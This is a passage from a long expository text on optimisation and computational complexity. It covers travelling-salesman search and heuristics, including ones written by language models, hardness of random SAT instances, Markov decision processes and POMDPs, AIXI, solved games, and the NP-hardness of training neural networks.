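For the Dutch tour, the linear program gave a starting bound 1,782 metres below the optimum. The first split produced two subproblems, with bounds 115 and 146 metres higher. The overall bound is the lower of the two, so it rose by 115 metres, and raising it much further meant splitting both subproblems. If every split had raised both bounds by at least 115 metres, 16 rounds would have closed the gap, with about 131,000 subproblems. Each additional 115 metres in the starting gap would have doubled that number. The actual search needed almost three times 131,000 subproblems, so later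 splits must often have raised the bounds by less.

A better tour also narrows the gap, because the search can discard more subproblems. After 68 years of processor time, the Dutch search found a tour 131 metres shorter than the one from LKH. According to the University of Waterloo, Helsgaun's program merged the two tours and saved another 185 metres, which left a gap of 43 metres. In the two earlier road-map records, the heuristic tour had been optimal.

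Throughout the search, branch and bound reports the largest possible gap between its best solution so far and the optimum. A user can therefore accept a solution known to be within 1% of the optimum, as a haulier would, long before the search finishes.

### Local search, Lin–Kernighan and simulated annealing

Heuristics find the tours that these proofs then confirm. In the 1990s David Johnson and Lyle McGeoch tested several heuristics on random maps. Always going to the nearest unvisited city gave tours about 25% longer than a lower bound on the shortest possible tour. The excess fell to about 5% with local search that exchanges two links at a time, about 3% with local search that exchanges three, and about 2% with the method that Shen Lin and Brian Kernighan published in 1973.

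The Lin–Kernighan method decides how many links to replace as it goes. Suppose it removes a 10 km link and joins one of the loose ends to another city with a 4 km link, a gain of 6 km. It must then remove a link at that city, which creates a new loose end, and it continues in the same way as long as the removed links are longer in total than the added ones. At each stage it also calculates the length of the tour it would get by joining the loose ends, and it finally keeps the shortest tour. This lets it find rearrangements of many links even when none of the smaller exchanges along the way would shorten the tour. LKH normally considers only five promising links at each city, which keeps the search fast.

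When even this gets stuck, a program can change the tour at random and start improving it again. It can also combine good tours. These tend to share most of their links, so the program can keep the shared links and search for the best choice among the rest. Helsgaun found the optimal Korean tour by merging 47 tours.

Simulated annealing escapes local optima by sometimes accepting a worse option. It always accepts an improvement, and it accepts a change that makes the tour Δ longer with probability

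e^(−Δ/T)

where T is a "temperature" that the program gradually lowers. If T is 2 km, it accepts a detour of 2 km about 37% of the time. If T is 0.2 km, it does so about once in 22,000 tries. Bruce Hajek proved in 1988 that the method will almost certainly end at a global optimum if it cools slowly enough, but the schedule that guarantees this can take longer than trying every option. In practice, people cool much faster and give up the guarantee.

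### Heuristics written by AI systems

Since 2023, researchers have used language models to write heuristics. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, uses language models to generate changes to a program, scores each new version automatically and builds on the best ones. According to Google, it produced a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. The company also tried it on more than 50 open mathematical problems, many of which ask for the best arrangement of points or shapes. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%.

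Anyone can check a new arrangement by measuring it, but it is harder to tell whether other methods could have found it. Koch's co-author Timo Berthold and several colleagues gave some of these problems to two general-purpose solvers, Xpress and SCIP. Without special adjustments, the solvers matched AlphaEvolve's solutions and in several cases improved on them.

Independent tests of packing rules have been less favourable. The task is to fit items into as few boxes as possible, placing each one as it arrives. In 2025, Kevin Sim, Quentin Renau and Emma Hart compared rules written by language models with long-established simple ones across a wide range of benchmarks. Most of the new rules worked well only on instances similar to those they were developed for.

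Programming contests provide a stricter comparison, because the organisers set a new problem and score the entries. In July 2025, an OpenAI model came second in the ten-hour heuristic final of the AtCoder World Tour in Tokyo, behind Przemysław Dębiak, who scored about 9.5% more. In December, Sakana AI's ALE-Agent beat about 800 human entrants in a four-hour AtCoder contest. Both systems wrote and improved programs that searched for solutions.

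On the travelling salesman problem, specialised programs had set a much higher standard. Wizwand's *Traveling Salesperson Problem on TSPLIB rl1304* lists a comparison from September 2025 on one instance with 1,304 cities:

| Method | Above the optimum | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Concorde | 0% | 26 seconds |
| ViTSP, in which a model picks parts of the tour for a solver to improve | 0.14% | 27 seconds |
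| LKH-3, default settings | 0.55% | not listed |
| Farthest insertion, a simple rule from the 1970s | 23% | 0.6 seconds |
| Attention model, a neural network that builds the tour | 38% | 1 second |
| EoH, heuristics written by a language model | 90% | 42 seconds |

Among the entries that use AI, the one closest to the optimum passes the detailed work to a conventional solver, but one instance isn't enough to rank the methods in general.

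*FormuEvo* (2026) also leaves the solving to existing software and uses a language model to improve how the problem is written, which can make a large difference. Suppose a company may send any of 50 parcels in a van, but only if it hires the van. Let y be 1 if the company hires the van and 0 if it doesn't. One way to write this is to limit the number of parcels sent to 50 times y. Another is to write a separate rule for each parcel that lets it travel only if y is 1. Both allow the same real plans. But when a solver permits fractions, the first lets it send one parcel by hiring a fiftieth of a van, while the second makes it hire the whole van and so gives a much better bound.

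### Which instances are hard?

To study typical instances, researchers often generate 3-SAT formulas at random. Each clause contains three different variables, and a coin toss decides whether to negate each one. Any assignment of values to the variables satisfies such a clause with probability 7/8, so a formula with n variables and m clauses has on average 2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ solutions. Above about 5.19 clauses per variable, this average shrinks towards zero as n grows, so almost no large formula has a solution.

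In experiments the change comes earlier, at about 4.27 clauses per variable. At that point, about half of the formulas with 1,000 variables have no solutions, but the average number of solutions is still about 10⁵³ because a few formulas have enormous numbers of them. In 1992 David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Hector Levesque found that the hardest formulas for a backtracking solver lie near this threshold. Formulas with far fewer clauses have so many solutions that the solver soon finds one, while those with far more lead it to contradictions early.

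Random formulas above the threshold are easier, but still hard. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that, at any fixed ratio, almost every random unsatisfiable formula requires an exponentially long proof in the resolution proof system. When a clause-learning solver establishes that a formula has no solution, its run amounts to a resolution proof, as Krüger and colleagues note. The basic method therefore takes exponential time on these formulas, even if P = NP.

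It also takes exponential time on some formulas that people find trivial. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution needs exponentially many steps to show that n + 1 guests cannot each have a private room in a hotel with n rooms. An integer-programming solver can add up the inequalities and get the contradiction n + 1 ≤ n. Whether an instance is easy thus depends partly on the method.

### Structure that makes instances easy

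Finding the largest independent set is easy when the network is a tree. We start at the outermost points and work inwards. For each point, we store the size of the best set in its branch that includes the point and the size of the best set that leaves it out. If we include a point, we have to leave out its outer neighbours. If we leave it out, we can use the larger of the two stored sizes for each of those neighbours. This takes one pass through the network.

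The same idea works when a network is nearly a tree. Its treewidth measures how many points we must track at once as we work through it. A tree has treewidth 1, and a square grid with k points on each side has treewidth k. If the treewidth is w, we need to consider at most 2ʷ⁺¹ combinations at each step. With 10,000 points and a treewidth of 10, that is about 20 million combinations in total, which a laptop can handle in under a second. With a treewidth of 100, the method is infeasible because a single step can involve up to 2¹⁰¹ combinations.

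Other instances are easy because the bad cases depend on an exact coincidence of numbers. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced smoothed analysis in 2001 to study this. An adversary chooses the worst possible instance, and random noise slightly changes its numbers. An algorithm does well if its expected running time on the changed instance is polynomial. Spielman and Teng proved that a version of the simplex method, the standard way of solving linear programs, does well by this measure, even though it takes exponential time on some carefully built instances.

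Packing the van is another example. A load is worth considering only if no lighter load is worth at least as much. If n parcels weigh 1, 2, 4, 8 kg and so on, and each is worth £1 per kilogram, all 2ⁿ possible loads pass this test. René Beier and Berthold Vöcking showed that, after slight random changes to the values, the expected number of loads that pass grows only polynomially with n. An algorithm that stores only those loads therefore finds the exact optimum quickly.

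They also showed, under a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, that random changes do not make exact optima easy to find for problems that are NP-hard even when all the numbers are small, such as the travelling salesman problem. But random changes do help local search. Exchanging two links of a tour at a time can take exponentially many steps to reach a local optimum on some maps, but Matthias Englert, Heiko Röglin and Vöcking proved that the expected number of steps is polynomial after the cities are shifted slightly at random.

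### When random instances stay hard

In a large random network with many links at each point, simple rules find independent sets about half as large as the largest. Researchers have looked for a fast algorithm that does better by a fixed factor since the 1970s. In 2014 David Gamarnik and Madhu Sudan found a possible reason why they had failed. Any two sets close to the largest size share either many of their points or few, never an amount in between, which is now called the overlap gap property.

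The gap rules out algorithms that are stable, meaning that a small change to the network changes their answer only a little. Suppose we turn one random network into an unrelated one by replacing a few links at a time. The algorithm's first and last answers have few points in common. Because its answer changes gradually, some answer along the way must share an intermediate number of points with the first. Later work showed that the gap also holds between sets from different networks in this process, so the algorithm's sets can't all be close to the largest size. Gamarnik and Sudan's original proof instead kept the network fixed and gradually changed the algorithm's random choices. Researchers have since extended the argument to all sets larger than about half the maximum.

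Many common methods are stable, including many forms of local search that run for a limited number of steps. But an overlap gap does not prove that a problem is hard for every algorithm. Random systems of linear equations in which each variable is 0 or 1 and only whether a sum is odd or even matters can have such a gap, yet eliminating variables one by one solves them in polynomial time. This method is not stable, because changing one equation can change the whole solution.

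Cryptographers need almost every instance to be hard for every algorithm. NP-hardness isn't enough, because it guarantees only that some instances are hard. The RSA system uses the product of two large random primes, which is easy to compute but seems hard to factor. In 2020 a team used about 2,700 years of processor time to factor a 250-digit product, and ordinary RSA keys have 617 digits. Factoring can be written as a SAT formula that describes the multiplication step by step. For two 100-bit primes, the formula has only tens of thousands of variables. General SAT solvers make little progress on it, although they solve some formulas from industry with millions of variables.

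Factoring may have a fast method that nobody has found, and it isn't known to be NP-hard. In 1996 Miklós Ajtai gave firmer grounds for believing that some random instances are hard, using lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. He proved that any algorithm able to solve a noticeable share of certain random lattice problems could be used to solve even the worst cases of related problems, such as approximating the shortest distance between grid points.

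### The no-free-lunch theorem

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved that all search methods perform equally well on average over every possible objective function. The theorem covers methods that use only the scores of the options they try and never try the same one twice.

Suppose there are three options, each with a score of 0 or 1, so there are eight possible lists of scores. Whichever option a method tries first, that option scores 1 on four of the lists. The second option it tries scores 1 on two of the remaining four, and the third scores 1 on one of the last two, which leaves only the list of all zeros. These counts are the same for every method, so across all eight lists, a method that climbs towards better scores does no better than one that heads for worse ones.

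This average gives equal weight to every function, and almost all functions have no pattern. With 100 yes-or-no choices, a typical function could only be written down as a list of 2¹⁰⁰ separate scores. An objective that someone can state in a sentence or store on a computer is a rare exception. The theorem also doesn't cover methods such as branch and bound, which use the constraints and the objective's formula as well as scores.

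In 2001 Chris Schumacher, Michael Vose and Darrell Whitley showed that all search methods perform equally well on average over a set of functions if and only if shuffling the scores among the options always gives a function in the set. Tour lengths don't meet this condition. Two tours that differ by a single exchange share all but two of their links, so their lengths are usually close, and shuffling the lengths among the tours would destroy that similarity.

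## How hard is it to maximise reward over time under uncertainty?

A haulier planning tomorrow's round makes one choice and knows every distance in advance. Other decisions come in a sequence, and chance affects where each one leads. A factory manager decides every morning whether to run a machine or repair it, without knowing when it will wear out. Her best choice today depends on how it affects her later options.

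### Markov decision processes

The standard model of such problems is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for taking each action in each state, and the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. The agent always knows the current state. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state, and the objective function is the expected total reward. If the process never ends, a reward t steps in the future is usually multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor below 1.

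Suppose a machine in good condition earns £10 a day and has an even chance of being worn by the next morning. A worn machine earns £4 a day and stays worn until it is repaired. A repair takes a day, costs £5 and makes the machine good again. With γ = 0.9, running a worn machine for ever is worth 4 + 0.9 × 4 + 0.81 × 4 + …, or £40. Repairing it now and each time it wears out is worth £43.10, even though today's repair leaves the manager £9 worse off today than running it would.

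We can find the best policy from an equation that Richard Bellman published in the 1950s. Let V(s) be the most that an agent starting in state s can expect. Then:

V(s) = the largest value, over all actions a, of reward(s, a) + γ × (the average of V over the states that may follow).

A method called value iteration sets every V(s) to zero, then repeatedly recalculates the left side of the equation from the right. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so 132 rounds are enough to make it a million times smaller when γ = 0.9. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, each round takes about 10 million steps, so a computer doing a billion steps a second finishes all 132 in about 1.3 seconds. The method doesn't need to compare the 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible policies one by one.

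Value iteration slows down as γ approaches 1. Littman, Dean and Kaelbling (2013) explain in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* that linear programming avoids this slowdown and solves any MDP in time polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions and the number of digits in the probabilities and rewards. They add that the algorithms with this guarantee run very slowly in practice.

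Starting with any policy and improving the action in one state at a time can take exponential time. On one family of examples with N states, this method goes through 2^(N/2−2) policies before it reaches the best one, even though the starting policy differs from the best in only one state. For 100 states, that is about 3 × 10¹⁴ policies. Improving the actions in all states at once avoids this exponential growth if the discount factor γ is fixed.

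### When the states are too many to list

These polynomial guarantees apply when the input lists every state. A factory with 30 machines, each good or worn, has 2³⁰ states, or about a billion. With 400 machines, the number of states exceeds 10¹²⁰, Lloyd's estimate of how many operations the universe could have performed. The manager could solve 400 small problems separately if each machine had its own mechanic, but if all the machines share one mechanic, repairing one delays the others, so the manager has to consider them together.

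The rules for 400 machines may still fit on a page. To be efficient for such a short description, an algorithm would have to run in time polynomial in the logarithm of the number of states, which Littman and colleagues call a considerably more challenging task. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* reports that, for some very compact descriptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can compute the optimal policy. The result relies on EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. The hardest problems in EXPTIME provably lie outside P, so the result doesn't depend on assuming that P ≠ NP.

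Even writing down a policy can be infeasible. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) notes that a policy nominally needs an entry for every state. Researchers therefore use shorter forms, such as decision trees. The rule "Repair the worn machine with the most orders waiting" covers every state in a few words, but the best policy may have no short description.

### When the agent cannot see the state

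In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent doesn't see the state, only observations that depend on it. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives the example of an agent facing two closed doors, one of which hides a tiger. The agent loses 100 points if it opens the tiger's door and earns 10 if it opens the other. It can also listen, which loses it 1 point and indicates the correct side 85% of the time.

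At first the agent gives each side a probability of 50%. If it hears the tiger on the left, the probability that the tiger is there rises to 85%. Opening the right-hand door would earn 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points on average, so listening again is better. If the second sound also comes from the left, the probability rises to 0.85²/(0.85² + 0.15²), or about 97%, and opening the right-hand door would earn about 6.7 points on average. The best long-run policy is to listen until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. If listening is only 65% reliable, the difference has to be five.

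The agent's probabilities for the possible states are called its belief state, and they contain everything in its past that matters for the future. We can therefore treat a POMDP as an MDP whose states are beliefs. But there are infinitely many possible beliefs, so the agent can't make a table with one entry for each.

Another approach is to compare complete plans. A plan for T steps specifies a first action, a second action for each possible observation, a third for each possible pair of observations, and so on. With O possible observations, it specifies 1 + O + O² + … + O^(T−1) actions, which add up to (O^T − 1)/(O − 1). If there are A actions to choose from each time, the number of plans is therefore

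A^((O^T − 1)/(O − 1)),

the formula that *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps* (2007) gives. With two actions and two observations, there are 128 plans for three steps, about 2 × 10⁹ for five and about 9 × 10³⁰⁷ for ten. Each extra step squares the number of plans and then doubles it.

Most plans can usually be discarded, because whatever the agent believes, some other plan is at least as good. Kaelbling and colleagues' algorithm builds plans backwards from the last step and discards these as it goes. They note that every plan could in principle be the best for some belief, leaving none to discard, but that this seems to be rare.

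### How hidden information makes planning harder

The next table shows the complexity of five planning problems. In the second, third and fourth rows, the number of steps is smaller than the number of states.

| What the agent knows | Complexity | Meaning of the class |
|---|---|---|
| The current state | P-complete | P: an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time |
| No observations | NP-complete | NP: "yes" answers have short proofs |
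| Partial observations | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE: an algorithm can solve it with polynomial memory, however long it takes |
| Partial observations, shared among two or more cooperating agents | NEXP-complete | NEXP: "yes" answers have proofs that an algorithm can check in exponential time |
| Partial observations, with no limit on the number of steps | Undecidable | No algorithm answers every instance correctly, even with unlimited time |

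Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved the first three results in 1987, in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*. Turning a 3-SAT formula into a planning problem shows where the difficulty comes from. The process picks one clause at random and hides it from the agent. The agent then sets the variables one at a time and earns 1 point if these settings make the hidden clause true.

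The agent can't see the clause, so it has to satisfy every clause to be sure of a reward of 1. If it could see the clause, it would only have to make one of three literals true. The best expected reward is therefore 1 exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A state records only the hidden clause, how many variables the agent has set and whether the clause is true yet, so a formula with 1,000 clauses and 100 variables needs only about 200,000 states.

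Now suppose a coin sets every second variable and the agent sees each toss before its next choice. To be sure of the point, the agent needs a good reply to every sequence of tosses. With 50 tosses there are 2⁵⁰ sequences, so a complete plan can be far too long to write down or check. Deciding whether any plan guarantees the point is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains NP, and most theorists think it is larger, but nobody has proved that it is larger even than P.

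Doing the hard computation in advance probably doesn't solve the problem either. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis show that, even with unlimited preparation, an agent with only polynomial time and memory for choosing its actions most likely can't follow an optimal policy in every POMDP.

Finding a good policy can be infeasible even when it need not be optimal. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that, for several kinds of POMDP, polynomial-time algorithms cannot guarantee a policy within a constant factor of the best, though some of these results assume that certain complexity classes differ. Restricting the search to small policies makes the problem somewhat easier, but *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* finds that even calculating the expected reward of a given small policy is complete for PP, a class between NP and PSPACE. PP problems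 involve deciding, roughly, whether most of the possible outcomes of a random process are favourable.

### Cooperating agents and endless horizons

Robots on a football team share an objective, but each sees only part of the pitch and can tell the others very little. In 2002, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that planning for even two such agents is NEXP-complete. P ≠ NEXP is a proven result, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists for this problem, even if P = NP.

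The proof uses a puzzle in which a huge board must be covered with tiles so that all neighbouring tiles match. The process picks two squares at random and shows each agent one of them, and each agent names a tile for its square. They lose points if the squares are the same or adjacent and their tiles don't fit together. A single agent that saw both squares would only have to name two matching tiles, but two agents that cannot communicate have to agree beforehand on a tile for every square. The size of a board with 2⁵⁰ squares on each side can be written in about 50 binary digits, but the agreement has to cover 2¹⁰⁰ squares. The full construction is more complicated, because the process has too few states to store both squares.

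In *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that when there is no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can always decide whether some plan does better than a given threshold. The result also holds when rewards are discounted.

With discounting, however, an algorithm can approximate the best value as closely as we like, as Kaelbling and colleagues explain. If γ = 0.9 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, everything after the first 66 steps adds less than 0.01 to the total, so an algorithm can ignore those steps if an error of 0.01 is acceptable. The algorithm may still never be able to tell whether the exact value is above the threshold, because if the two are equal, every approximation will leave the question open. Approximating the value can also take an extreme amount of computation.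 With two actions and two observations, the number of 66-step plans has about 2 × 10¹⁹ digits. Without discounting, even approximating the best value is undecidable.

### Calculating what to believe

The agent with the tiger could update its beliefs with one division because there were only two states. With 100 yes-or-no variables, there are 2¹⁰⁰ states, and an agent can't store a probability for each. A Bayesian network avoids this by listing, for each variable, the few others that directly influence it and how they change its probability. But in 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that calculating exact probabilities from such a network is NP-hard.

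A network can represent a 3-SAT formula. Fair coin tosses set the formula's variables, and further variables record whether each clause is true and whether all the clauses so far are true. The probability that the last variable is true equals the share of settings that satisfy the formula, so it is above zero exactly when the formula is satisfiable. For the three-clause formula we translated into triangles earlier, five of the eight settings satisfy it, so the probability is 5/8.

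We can estimate this probability by tossing the coins repeatedly. About 10,000 trials are enough to come within 0.01 of it 95% of the time. But an agent usually needs a probability given something it has observed, and in 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that even approximating such probabilities to within any fixed error below one half is NP-hard.

To see why, suppose we observe that every clause is true and estimate the probability that x is true. If x is false in every solution, the estimate has to be below one half, and if x is true in every solution, it has to be above one half. So if we set x to true when the estimate is above one half and to false otherwise, some solution has that value of x, provided the formula has a solution at all. Repeating this for each variable produces a solution if one exists. Coin tossing is too slow to give us these estimates, because if a formula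 with 100 variables has a single solution, we would expect to wait about 10³⁰ trials before every clause was true once.

As with finding independent sets, inference is easy in practice for many networks. Exact inference is fast if each variable has few direct influences and the network has a small treewidth.

### AIXI

The planning problems above supply the agent with the correct probabilities. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, starts without knowing them. It considers every environment that a computer program can describe and gives simpler ones more weight. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, define a version that can maximise many objectives other than reward. Its belief is the mixture

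ξ = the sum, over all environments ν, of 2^(−K(ν)) × ν,

where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes ν. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and each additional bit halves the weight. AIXI follows the policy with the highest expected utility under this mixture. As it acts, environments that predicted its observations poorly lose influence.

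No computer can run AIXI. Some programs in the mixture eventually stop making predictions but keep running for ever. Wyeth and Hutter note that no algorithm can find and remove all such programs. Doing so would require solving a form of the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. The function K is incomputable for a similar reason.

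Jan Leike and Hutter showed that a policy within any chosen distance of AIXI's value is computable in the limit. This means a program can keep revising its choice of action and will eventually settle on a good one, but it has no general way to tell when it has settled. A search over finer and finer grids has the same weakness when we know only that a function is continuous.

Hutter also designed a computable variant, AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps to choose an action. After a long initial search for proofs that the programs never overestimate the reward they will obtain, AIXItl takes roughly t × 2ˡ steps to choose each action. If l is 400, which is enough for 50 characters of ordinary text, choosing one action takes more operations than Lloyd's limit for the universe.

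In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues ran an approximation that needed far less computation and worked on ordinary computers. They replaced the set of all programs with a family of simple models that predict the next observation from recent ones, and they sampled possible futures instead of considering them all. Their agent learned small tasks such as the tiger problem, tic-tac-toe and a simplified form of poker. These changes made the method practical, but the agent can learn only patterns that the simpler models can express.

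### Objectives with no best policy

Unlimited computing power would not help if no optimum exists. Wyeth and Hutter give the example of an agent that can act or wait at each step. Its only reward is 1 − 1/t, where t is the step at which it first acts. Acting at step 2 earns 0.5, and acting at step 100 earns 0.99. Waiting one more step before acting would always earn more, but waiting forever earns nothing, so no policy is optimal.

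The agent can get as close to 1 as it likes, but no policy is optimal. Discounting restores an optimum here. With γ = 0.9, the best time to act is step 4, because waiting longer loses more to the discount than it gains in reward. More generally, Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous, meaning that events far enough in the future can change the total only slightly. The utility function in the undiscounted example isn't continuous, because waiting a million steps and then acting earns almost 1, while waiting forever earns 0.

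### Chess and checkers

In chess, both players see the whole board, and the uncertainty comes from the opponent's replies. If both sides play perfectly, the result is always the same, either a win for White, a win for Black or a draw, and is called the value of the game. In principle, we can find it by working backwards from the final positions, choosing the best move for the player whose turn it is.

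Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that chess on an n × n board is EXPTIME-complete, if we leave out the rule that limits how long a game can go without a capture or a pawn move. No polynomial-time algorithm can therefore determine who wins from every position on every size of board, whether or not P = NP. The theorem is about how the difficulty grows with the size of the board, so it doesn't establish how hard the ordinary 8 × 8 game is. That game has roughly 5 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions, and nobody knows its result under perfect play. Researchers have published complete tables of perfect play only for positions with a few pieces left, including all those with seven or fewer.

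Yet chess programs have been stronger than the best human players for about two decades. A conventional program looks several moves ahead, estimates a score for each position it reaches, and works backwards from those scores. It skips moves that cannot affect its choice. Once it finds a reply that makes a move worse than one it has already examined, it ignores the other replies to that move. With 35 legal moves in each position, there are about 3 × 10¹⁵ ways to play the next ten moves, counting each player's moves separately. If the program always examines the best move first, it needs to score only about 10⁸ of the resulting positions. It then chooses the best move according to its estimated scores, which may not be the best move in the game.

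Checkers, or draughts, has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions. In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues announced that perfect play from the start leads to a draw, after work that began in 1989. They calculated the value of every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 4 × 10¹³ positions, and then searched forward from the opening until the lines of play reached them. Proving that a player can avoid losing requires only one good reply to each of the opponent's moves, so they could leave most of the remaining positions unexamined.

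John Michael Robson proved in 1984 that checkers on an n × n board is also EXPTIME-complete, but Schaeffer's team still solved the ordinary game. Their program, Chinook, did not need the solution to play well. It won the man–machine world championship in 1994, thirteen years before they solved the game, when the human champion, Marion Tinsley, withdrew because of illness after six draws.

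## How can neural networks be trained if optimal training is NP-hard?

Much like Chinook's programmers, engineers who train neural networks get good results without finding the best solution. A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as a photograph into an output such as a label. Training it means choosing weights that make its outputs match a set of examples.

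Complexity theorists mostly study networks with one layer of hidden units between the inputs and the output. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant, and passes on the result if it is positive or 0 if it is not. Engineers call this a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. A network with k such units computes

φ(x) = the sum, over the units j, of aⱼ × max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ).

Here x is the list of inputs, wⱼ·x is unit j's weighted sum and bⱼ is its constant. The factor aⱼ is 1 or −1, since wⱼ and bⱼ can absorb the size of any other factor. An instance of the training problem consists of n data points, a label for each, and the number of units. The objective function is the training error, such as the sum of squared differences between the network's outputs and the labels, and the task is to minimise it. In the yes-or-no version, the task is to decide whether some choice of weights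 brings the error down to a given target.

### The hardness results

In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that training a neural network of only three units, two hidden and one output, is NP-complete, as Lee (2026) recounts in *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*. Theirs were threshold units, which output 1 if the weighted sum of their inputs exceeds a limit and 0 otherwise.

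A single threshold unit labels points according to which side of a flat boundary they are on, and linear programming quickly finds a boundary that fits the data if there is one. Two hidden units give two boundaries. If the network outputs 1 only when both hidden units output 1, a point labelled 0 must be on the 0 side of at least one boundary, but the label doesn't determine which. With 100 such points, there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to assign each point to one of the two boundaries.

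Blum and Rivest's proof applies only when the number of inputs can grow. In 2018, Raman Arora and colleagues published an exact algorithm for training a ReLU network with d inputs and k units on n data points, which takes roughly 2ᵏ × n^(dk) steps. With two inputs, ten units and 1,000 data points, that is about 10⁶³ steps. Arora and colleagues asked whether the time could be polynomial in n and k if the number of inputs stayed fixed. Froese and Hertrich (2024), in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, proved that it cannot, unless P = NP. The problem is NP-hard with only two inputs, even when the task is only to decide whether zero error is possible.

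This problem is in NP when the network has one output, but probably not when it has two. *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2022) shows that training with two outputs is as hard as deciding whether a polynomial in many variables, with whole-number coefficients, equals zero for some real values of the variables. The class of such problems, the existential theory of the reals (∃ℝ), contains NP and lies within PSPACE, and most theorists think it is larger than NP. Even when the data are all whole numbers, an exact fit sometimes requires irrational weights, such as √2.

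This class has no counterpart to SAT or integer-programming software. The known exact algorithms take at least exponential time in the number of variables. But Bertschinger and colleagues stress that their result doesn't rule out good heuristics, such as gradient descent. Rounded weights are also usually good enough in practice.

Lee's own result, from October 2026, is about choosing a network's size. The task is to find the fewest ReLU units, in two hidden layers, that approximate a target function within a given tolerance, where the target is also described by a network. The proof turns a 3-SAT formula into a target with one input between 0 and 1, whose binary digits represent the values of the formula's variables. The target rises to 1 around every input whose digits satisfy the formula. If the formula has no solution, the target is so close to 0 everywhere that a network with no units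 approximates it. If the formula has a solution, the network needs at least three units.

This proof uses an extremely small tolerance. With 100 variables, the area between the target and its approximation must be less than 2⁻¹⁰⁴, or about 5 × 10⁻³². So the proof doesn't show that finding the smallest network is hard at an ordinary tolerance such as 1%.

### How data points force a choice

As with the quadratic for cliques, smoothly varying weights can encode all-or-nothing choices. Froese and Hertrich force these choices with the positions of the data points. With two inputs, we can picture the network's output as the height of a landscape over a flat map. Each ReLU unit adds one straight crease to the landscape, and four units with parallel creases can form a long ridge with the cross-section

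max(0, t + 2) − max(0, t + 1) − max(0, t − 1) + max(0, t − 2),

where t is the distance north of the ridge's centre line. The height rises from 0 to 1 between t = −2 and t = −1, stays at 1 until t = 1, and is back to 0 at t = 2.

Froese and Hertrich arrange data points so that a landscape with only four creases can fit them in just a few ways. Thirteen points on a north–south line fix the cross-section there. Nine points on each of two nearby lines, one on either side of the first, stop the creases from crossing between the lines. A few more points, all with label 0, rule out all but the chosen directions for the ridge.

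Suppose the ridge may run either due east or north-east. Four kilometres east of the starting point, the eastward ridge would extend from 2 km south to 2 km north, and the north-eastward ridge from 2 km to 6 km north. A data point 2 km north lies on the edge of both, where the height is 0. A ridge in any direction between the two would pass over this point and give it a positive height, which contradicts its label of 0.

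The proof starts from a version of 3-SAT in which exactly one of the three variables in each clause must be true. Each clause has a group of points that allows one of three ridges, one for each variable that could be the true one. Each variable has a group that allows one of two ridges, one for true and one for false. Froese and Hertrich put a point with label 1 where the ridge for "v is the true variable in this clause" would cross the ridge for "v is false". The height there would be 2 with both ridges and 0 with neither, so the network must have exactly one of them to fit the point. It therefore has the clause's ridge for v exactly when it has the ridge for "v is true".

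One of their examples is a formula with three clauses and five variables, which makes eight groups. The network has 32 units, four for each group, and there are 279 data points. Some choice of weights fits all the points exactly if and only if the formula has a solution.

Because any multiple of zero is zero, the proof also rules out approximation by any factor. Froese and Hertrich leave open whether their result extends to getting within a fixed amount of the smallest error.

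### More units than data points

The proof works because creases are scarce. Fitting the 279 points takes all 32 units, which leaves none to spare for getting around the choices. With at least as many hidden units as data points, a network can fit any data exactly, as long as identical inputs have identical labels. Suppose there is one input, and the labels at x = 1, 2 and 3 are 2, 5 and 1. Three units are enough:

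2 × max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1) − 7 × max(0, x − 2).

The first unit gives the right value at x = 1. The second is still 0 there, so we can use it to correct the value at x = 2 without changing the value at x = 1, and the third corrects x = 3 in the same way. When there are many input variables, we can first project the data onto a line on which no two different points coincide. With 279 units, this method would fit the data in Froese and Hertrich's example whether or not the formula had a solution, so we couldn't use a perfect fit to determine whether it had one.

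A perfect fit to the training data may also be useless for predicting new cases. At x = 4 the formula above gives −3, which is lower than any label in the data. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained a standard image network on 50,000 images with random labels. The network learned to fit every label, but it did no better than guessing on new images.

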